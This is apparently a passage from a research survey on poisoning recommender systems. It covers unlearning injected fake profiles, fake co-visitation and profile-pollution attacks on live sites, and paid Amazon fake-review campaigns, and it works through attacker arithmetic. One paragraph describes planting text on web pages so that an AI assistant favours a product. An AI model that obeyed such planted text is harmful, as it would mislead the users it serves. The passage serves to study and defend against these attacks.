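*ERASE* tests repeated unlearning by a platform. Lubitzsch and colleagues added spam equal to 1% of the training data, removed it in batches of 256 fake users, and then compared the accuracy of the resulting recommendations with that of a retrained model. SCIF uses a step like the one described above. The other three methods in the table are general-purpose entries from a 2023 competition. They disturb or reset parts of the model and then train it further.

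| Method | Dunnhumby (shopping) | TaFeng (groceries) | RSC15 (online shop) | NowP (music) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIF | +5.1% | −1.2% | 0.0% | −4.6% |
| Fanchuan | +9.9% | −7.1% | −22.8% | −17.0% |
| Kookmin | +4.9% | −2.1% | −20.5% | −34.7% |
| Seif | +2.7% | −11.6% | −99.9% | −23.3% |

SCIF performed within about 5% of retraining or better. Seif destroyed the recommender's performance on RSC15, which would be worse than the damage from most of the attacks it was meant to repair. Lubitzsch and colleagues think a method must be a thousand times faster than retraining to be practical, and they find most current methods too slow or not effective enough.

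These figures measure only accuracy, and a model can regain accuracy while still favouring the attacker's item. *MUBox* (2025) found a similar problem in image classifiers, where several unlearning methods improved test accuracy but left the attack's success rate high.

Lubitzsch, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning for Generative Recommendation*, inject a 1% bandwagon attack into three Amazon datasets and measure the promotion itself by recording how often the target appears in top-ten lists. In the table, the reference is the target's hit rate after full retraining without the injected data, and each gap is the average distance from that reference in percentage points. Fine-tuning normally means training the poisoned model further on the clean data.

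| Dataset | Reference hit rate | Gap while poisoned | Gap after fine-tuning | Poisoned model's accuracy, relative to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 0.072% | 0.902 | 0.767 | 95.4% |
| Sports | 0.139% | 0.168 | 0.281 | 100.0% |
| Toys | 0.073% | 0.221 | 0.823 | 97.8% |

Fine-tuning barely reduced the gap on Beauty and widened it on the other two datasets. Because the reference rates are close to zero, gaps of this size must mostly be extra exposure for the target. This casts doubt on the idea that continued training removes the effect of poisoning. The evidence is limited, since the results varied a lot between runs and fine-tuning on old data is different from learning from new customers. But a platform that updates its existing model each day, instead of retraining from scratch, shouldn't assume that the updates will remove an old attack.

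In generative recommenders, unlearning can also make the model less likely to recommend genuine products, because related items share codes. Suppose a model gives the target's three codes probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.10. A genuine product shares the first two codes and has 0.3 for the third, so its probability is 0.06. If unlearning halves the probability of the first code, the target falls to 0.05, but the genuine product also falls, to 0.03. This loss may not show up in an average over all items.

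As a remedy, Lubitzsch and colleagues propose adding a term to the training loss to protect the total probability of the target's eight nearest neighbours. They report that this brings the target's exposure back towards the reference, keeps more than 95% of the retrained model's accuracy, and takes about a thousandth of the time that retraining takes.

### What deletion cannot undo

All these tests assume that the platform has found every fake profile. In the one-item example, leaving one of the two fake ratings in place gives a prediction of 0.67, so about 54% of the damage remains. An attack with a trigger may survive partial removal better. *Delta-Influence* (2024) cites experiments outside recommendation in which removing a random half of the manipulated data and retraining failed to stop a simple backdoor, while removing all of it worked.

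Feedback is a harder problem, because the goal of unlearning is to match a model retrained on the remaining data. In the shop example, those data include the extra real clicks on A, so even perfect unlearning would leave A with 60% of the recommendations. The experiments don't include this effect, because the real users in a stored dataset made their choices before the attack. Nobody seems to have tested unlearning on a recommender whose users had been responding to poisoned recommendations.

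Lost accuracy should be easier to reverse. The differences in the last column of the Amazon table are small, and retraining removes them by definition. With an untargeted attack, the share of fake data also shrinks as real data arrives, unless bad recommendations have driven away the users who would have supplied it. But no one seems to have tracked an untargeted attack's effect on accuracy through successive rounds of new data.

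### How copies and disguises age

A platform can't retrain or unlearn a copy of its model that an attacker already has. The copy will become less like the original, though, and the weekly or monthly retraining described in *ERASE* suggests that this begins soon. If a shop replaced 5% of its products each month, only about 54% of the catalogue would be the same after a year. An attacker would have to keep querying the platform to keep the copy up to date.

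The four extraction and transfer studies discussed earlier compare the copy or the attack with a victim at only one point in time. A researcher could easily copy a recommender trained on the first half of a timestamped dataset, retrain the original on each later month, and record how agreement at 10 falls. No study seems to have done this, so there are no measurements of how long a stolen recommender stays useful.

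A platform can check stored profiles repeatedly, so a fake profile stays hidden only until the platform uses a method that can detect it. In *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, one attack's fake users chose items about as popular as those real users chose, but the fake users seemed to form clusters in the vectors that some recommenders learned. Once a platform has identified a few fake users, it can therefore investigate accounts with similar vectors, including accounts that passed every check years before.

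A platform can detect a past attack only if it still has the data. A company that deletes old logs but keeps updating the same model could lose the evidence of an attack while keeping some of its effects. No study seems to have run successive generations of detectors on the same fake profiles, although the published code for Leg-UP would let researchers recreate its 2022 profiles and test them against detectors from each year since.

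## Evidence from working platforms

Experiments on stored data leave out a platform's defences and its users' reactions. Researchers have tried a few attacks on working sites, mostly in the 2010s, which show what was possible on those sites at the time. Economists have also observed Amazon sellers paying for fake reviews, which shows what people do when they can make money from it.

Poisoning attacks are rarely tested on live platforms. *A Survey of Poisoning Attacks and Countermeasures in Recommender Systems*, the web page that accompanies the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, lists 31 attacks with the data each one used. Only one, from 2017, is listed as using YouTube, eBay or LinkedIn. Most of the others used stored datasets such as MovieLens.

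### Faking what people view together

That attack comes from Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*. It targets lists with titles like "People who viewed this also viewed". A site can fill such a list by counting co-visits, which are visits to two items by the same person, usually in one browsing session. It then corrects for popularity, because otherwise the same few bestsellers would appear on every list:

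similarity = co-visits / f(views of item A, views of item B)

YouTube's published formula multiplied the two view counts, while Amazon's took the square root of that product. Neither site needed vectors. The counts were shared across users, so false visits could change the recommendation list for everyone who opened the page.

Suppose an attacker wants a target video to appear on the list beside another video, the anchor. The last video on that list has 2,000 views and 400 co-visits with the anchor. The target has 400 views and no co-visits. Each fake co-visit also adds a view to the target, so after 100 of them it has 500 views and 100 co-visits. Both videos then have a co-visit-to-view ratio of 20%, and under YouTube's formula one more fake co-visit puts the target on the list. (The anchor's own views affect both scores equally.) Amazon's formula gives obscure items less of an advantage,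 so the attacker would need 224 fake co-visits.

An attacker with a limited number of fake visits has to choose anchors that many people view but whose recommendations can be changed without too many visits. Yang and colleagues formulate this choice as a linear optimisation problem. They spent about a week estimating what each site didn't reveal, then attacked for three weeks from a single server. On each site they tried to promote 20 items and demote 20 others.

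| Site | Places counted on each list | Result of promotion |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 9 | Average target reached the lists of more than 200 videos |
| eBay | 5 | Fewer lists than on YouTube, and a smaller share of attempts succeeded |
| Amazon | 4 | Some successes, counted only on pages that kept this type of list |
| Yelp | 3 | Average target reached the lists of more than 20 restaurants |
| LinkedIn | – | Average target gained about 15 appearances |

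On YouTube, more than half of the chosen anchors showed the target. Yang and colleagues attribute the weaker results on eBay to its hidden view counts, which made them guess and waste some of their visits. In their simulations, showing view counts only in bands of 2,000 cut the threat by about 40%. eBay also gave much more weight to visits from registered users, so they had to create accounts.

Other failures came from the way the sites worked. Amazon showed the list only for slow-selling products and, when sales picked up, replaced it with one based on purchases. Faking purchases would have cost too much, so the test didn't cover the purchase-based lists. On Yelp, some entries never moved, perhaps because their owners had paid for their position.

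Demotion took more fake visits than promotion. To push a video from third place off a list of nine, the attacker has to move seven other videos above it.

### How much exposure the attack bought

Yang and colleagues report that the anchors they won for the average YouTube target had more than 600,000 views in total. The videos had already received those views, so the figure measures their past popularity, not how many people saw the target during the attack.

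The figure of 200 lists can't be compared with the hit rates from offline experiments either, because hit rates count users. A video on 200 lists that hardly anyone opens might reach fewer people than a video on one list that a million people see.

Another of Yang and colleagues' YouTube tests measured a hit rate. They registered 25 accounts, had each watch up to 100 random videos, and then injected fake co-visits to try to get a target video into the accounts' personal top tens. The share of accounts that showed the target rose with the number of fake co-visits and fell when they counted fewer places on the list. However, the attack was aimed at those 25 accounts and used the lists of videos they had liked or subscribed to. In offline tests such as those in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026), the attacker doesn't know who the test users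 are, so the two sets of figures measure attacks of very different difficulty.

The live tests also provide little of the evidence needed to judge the survey's first impact. Yang and colleagues didn't measure whether recommendations became less useful to other visitors, and they recorded results only while the attack was running. New visits took 24 to 48 hours to affect the lists, but nobody knows how long the effect lasted after the visits stopped. They also report no comparison with items they didn't attack. This matters little for a video that reached 200 new lists, but it matters more when an item drops off a list of three, since that can happen without an attack.

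Still, this is direct evidence, though old, that outsiders could place chosen items on working sites by adding false data. None of the five sites challenged suspicious visitors with a CAPTCHA at the time, and Yang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the attack would work on the deep-learning recommender that Google had recently described for YouTube.

### The ethics of testing on real users

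Yang and colleagues knew that the attack would change what real people saw. They kept it small, reported it to the companies, and confirmed that the research was exempt from ethics board review. They judged the risk very low, since a few connections between items would change and some users would see an odd recommendation.

This assessment leaves out the owners of the items. A restaurant that disappears from its neighbours' lists may lose customers, and on LinkedIn the "items" were people. Yang and colleagues used only forty targets per site, but the precautions they describe don't include asking the owners for permission. *Reverse Attack* later read recommendations from live sites but tested its poisoning only on stored data. That choice protects bystanders, and it is one reason there is so little recent evidence from working platforms.

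### Changing one person's history

Profile pollution alters a single user's record, not the shared data. Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013), in *Take This Personally*, tried it on YouTube, Amazon and Google search, using web pages that made a visitor's browser send false views or searches to those sites.

Xing and colleagues' attack succeeded every time on new YouTube accounts. They promoted videos from 100 existing channels, and these target videos took both personalised places beside all 114 videos the researchers opened. Accounts with real viewing histories were somewhat less vulnerable. Of 22 volunteers who used YouTube heavily, 14 saw a target video beside each of the three videos they chose to watch.

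On Amazon, the attack put bestselling products on the home page about 78% of the time. The rate for gift cards was only 5%, partly because Amazon kept recommending its own gift cards. The attack was also less effective for obscure products, which had few links to other products in the catalogue.

The Google tests include some of the few measurements of duration on a live service. A version of the attack that exploited a person's most recent searches improved the position of 371 of 846 pages already on the first page of results, but the effect lasted at most four more searches or ten minutes. A version that exploited the longer search history worked on only 17% of such pages, but its effect lasted much longer. Of 100 pages promoted this way, 72 kept their improved position after 60 unrelated searches.

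These effects are large, but each was confined to one person. Correcting that person's history should undo the damage, and the platform has no poisoned model to retrain. The 64% success rate among volunteers therefore cannot be used to estimate how many users a poisoned recommender would affect.

One part of the study did change the shared data. Xing and colleagues wanted to promote one of their own videos, which had no links to others, so they asked volunteers to watch it right after another of their videos. Fewer than 70 views of each were enough for YouTube to connect the two. They then added one video to the histories of new accounts, and YouTube recommended the other. An attacker could use a little poisoning to link two videos and then use pollution to get one of them recommended to chosen people.

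In *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems Through Web Injection*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2020) later tested tampering with web traffic between a user and a site. They set this up on a computer, a router and a proxy server, and concluded that manipulating real recommenders in this way was "feasible and sometimes effective". The attack requires control of a device that the traffic passes through, which a seller with a few fake accounts wouldn't have. No published test since then seems to have poisoned a major platform's recommender and measured the result.

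### Sellers who bought reviews

The best record of real manipulation is *The Market for Fake Reviews* by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021). They identified buyers of fake reviews through private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. Anyone could find these groups by searching for "Amazon Review". On a typical day in 2020, they counted about 23 groups, with an average of 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews each, though many people belonged to several groups.

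Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants picked posts from these groups more or less at random and traced them to about 1,500 products on Amazon. They dated each product's campaign roughly by the first and last posts about it. Campaigns lasted 23 days on average, but half were over within six days. He et al. also followed 2,714 competing products whose sellers they had never seen buying reviews.

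The reviewers were real customers who bought the product, posted a five-star review, and got their money back from the seller. Sellers also offered a commission on about 15% of products, averaging about $6. Offline attackers work hard to generate profiles that look human, whereas these sellers paid people who already had a history of reviews.

He and colleagues calculate when buying a review is profitable. The seller bears the cost of making the product, plus sales tax, the PayPal fee and Amazon's commission. For a $25 product that costs $15 to make, with an 8% commission, one review costs about $19. Each genuine sale earns the seller $8, so the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. If the product cost $20 to make, it would take 8.1 extra sales. Buying reviews therefore makes more sense for goods that are cheap to produce. Attacks on competitors are unattractive because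 a seller who wanted a bad review of a rival's product would have to pay full price for it.

The table shows what happened to the products, with percentages converted from He and colleagues' logarithmic estimates. For sales rank and search position, a lower number is better.

| Measure | First two weeks of the campaign | Rest of the first month | After the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of each week's new ratings | Up 0.11 stars | No clear change | Falls below its starting level |
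| New reviews per week | Up 56% | Up 38% | Falls |
| Sales rank | Down 23% | Down 22% | Rises again |
| Position in search results | Down 34% | Down 35% | Stays improved for at least two months |

Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20. After the campaigns ended, the share of one-star reviews climbed, and for products that had been on sale for less than 60 days, it passed 20% within two months. He et al. conclude that most of the sellers were using the reviews to hide poor quality.

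### How much of this the reviews caused

Sellers often cut their prices and bought more advertising during a campaign, so the table alone can't show that the reviews raised sales. To separate these causes, He et al. used a period in mid-March 2020 when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers who happened to recruit reviewers around then got little benefit from the reviews, so their 74 products served as a comparison group for the other 1,307.

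Buying reviews changed the natural logarithm of sales rank by −0.375 relative to the comparison group. He et al. describe this as a 45.5% reduction, but it is a fall of about 31%. The smaller figure also fits their other results. Sales rank rose by 22% in the comparison group, and a 31% fall from that level leaves the products with purchased reviews about 16% below where they started, which is the overall effect He et al. report.

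Paid reviewers presumably bought the comparison products too, so their purchases would largely cancel out and the remaining difference would come from other customers. However, the estimate is for sales rank, and a 31% better rank doesn't mean 31% more sales.

### Stars or rankings

A fake review can raise sales in two ways. Shoppers may trust the higher rating, or Amazon's software may show the product to more people. Only the second involves a manipulated ranking system, and the study can't fully separate the two effects.

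The improved search position suggests that the software responded. But the comparison based on the March deletions covers sales, not search position, so lower prices and advertising could also have contributed to the change in position. The sellers also told reviewers to find the product by searching for certain keywords, to avoid sending them a direct link. If Amazon's ranking took account of which products people bought after a search, those purchases could have moved the product up even if nobody had written a review.

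Sales fell afterwards while search position held, so He and colleagues attribute the fall to worse ratings rather than lower visibility. The search position might have held because genuine purchases outlasted the fake ones, as in the earlier example of the two products, or because Amazon's formula changed slowly.

Search results are also different from personal recommendations, and He and colleagues didn't record which products appeared in "also viewed" lists or on customers' home pages. Amazon could find out how much the ranking contributed to sales by calculating rankings without the suspect reviews for a random group of shoppers, while showing everyone the same stars. If the product sold equally well to both groups, the ranking would have contributed little.

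### Frauds that resemble poisoning

Other kinds of online manipulation need similar care. *IndirectAD* cites fake accounts on Facebook and Twitter as a practical example because they feed poisoned data to the platforms' recommenders. They may well do so, but a fake account can also mislead people who read its posts directly. *CoSimRec* makes a more careful distinction, saying that a coordinated campaign penetrates a recommender when the platform mistakes the campaign's activity for relevance and shows the content to other users. Its simulations measure this by comparing each attack with an otherwise identical run without an attack, a comparison that isn't available to outsiders watching a real platform.

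In streaming fraud, someone uses automated accounts to play songs, then collects the royalties. Royalties depend on the number of plays, so the fraud can pay even if the service never recommends the songs. It is poisoning only if the plays enter the recommender's training data and change what other people hear. We therefore can't infer how many recommendations were affected from a figure for fraudulent streams.

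When someone plants text on a web page to make an AI assistant favour a product, the assistant reads that text while answering a question, and its trained parameters stay the same. If the page's owner removes the text, it should no longer affect the next answer drawn from that page. A poisoned recommender, by contrast, would keep its bias until someone retrained or repaired it.

### The attacks nobody reports

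Most figures on manipulation cover only what the platforms found. Suppose two services each delete 1,000 fake accounts in a year, but one had 1,100 and the other had 100,000. Their reports would look the same, although the first caught 91% and the second caught 1%. If deletions double the following year, the cause could be more fraud or a better detector.

He and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they found the review buyers on Facebook, without relying on Amazon's detection. They could then check how Amazon treated products whose sellers were known to buy reviews. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of those products' reviews. The deleted reviews had higher ratings, more photographs and longer text than the rest, which suggests that Amazon was choosing its targets fairly well. But it took more than 100 days on average to delete a review, with a median of 53 days, and most campaigns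 were over by then.

This is the nearest thing to field evidence on unnoticeability. It shows that manipulation often went unpunished for long enough to be profitable, but not that the reviews were undetectable. The 43% figure isn't a detection rate, because nobody knows how many of the products' reviews were fake, and Amazon may have blocked other fake reviews before they appeared. The sample is also limited to sellers who advertised in groups that a stranger could join. He and colleagues saw almost no well-known brands there, and they note that such brands might use more private channels.

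There seems to be no public field evidence that poisoning attacks reduce accuracy. A platform would see a drop in accuracy in its own data, but it would have to separate the effect of an attack from those of a new catalogue, a holiday or a software change, and it would have little reason to publish the result. The live tests instead show control over where particular items appear, which the survey includes under availability.

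The field evidence on replication consists of researchers' own tests, such as the lists that *Reverse Attack* reproduced from Airbnb and Amazon. There seems to be no documented case of a company running a competing service on a stolen recommender. An operator might find a burst of unusual requests in its logs but could not see what the requester did with the responses.

Platforms could fill part of this gap without revealing much about their systems. A company could create its own fake accounts, keep their identities from its detection team, and leave their data out of the model that serves customers. It could then publish what share of the accounts the team found and how long that took. A count of deleted accounts doesn't give that share, because the total number of fake accounts is unknown. The company could also retrain a private copy of the recommender with the missed accounts included,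 to measure how much they changed the recommendations. The results would cover only the types of attack the company thought to imitate.
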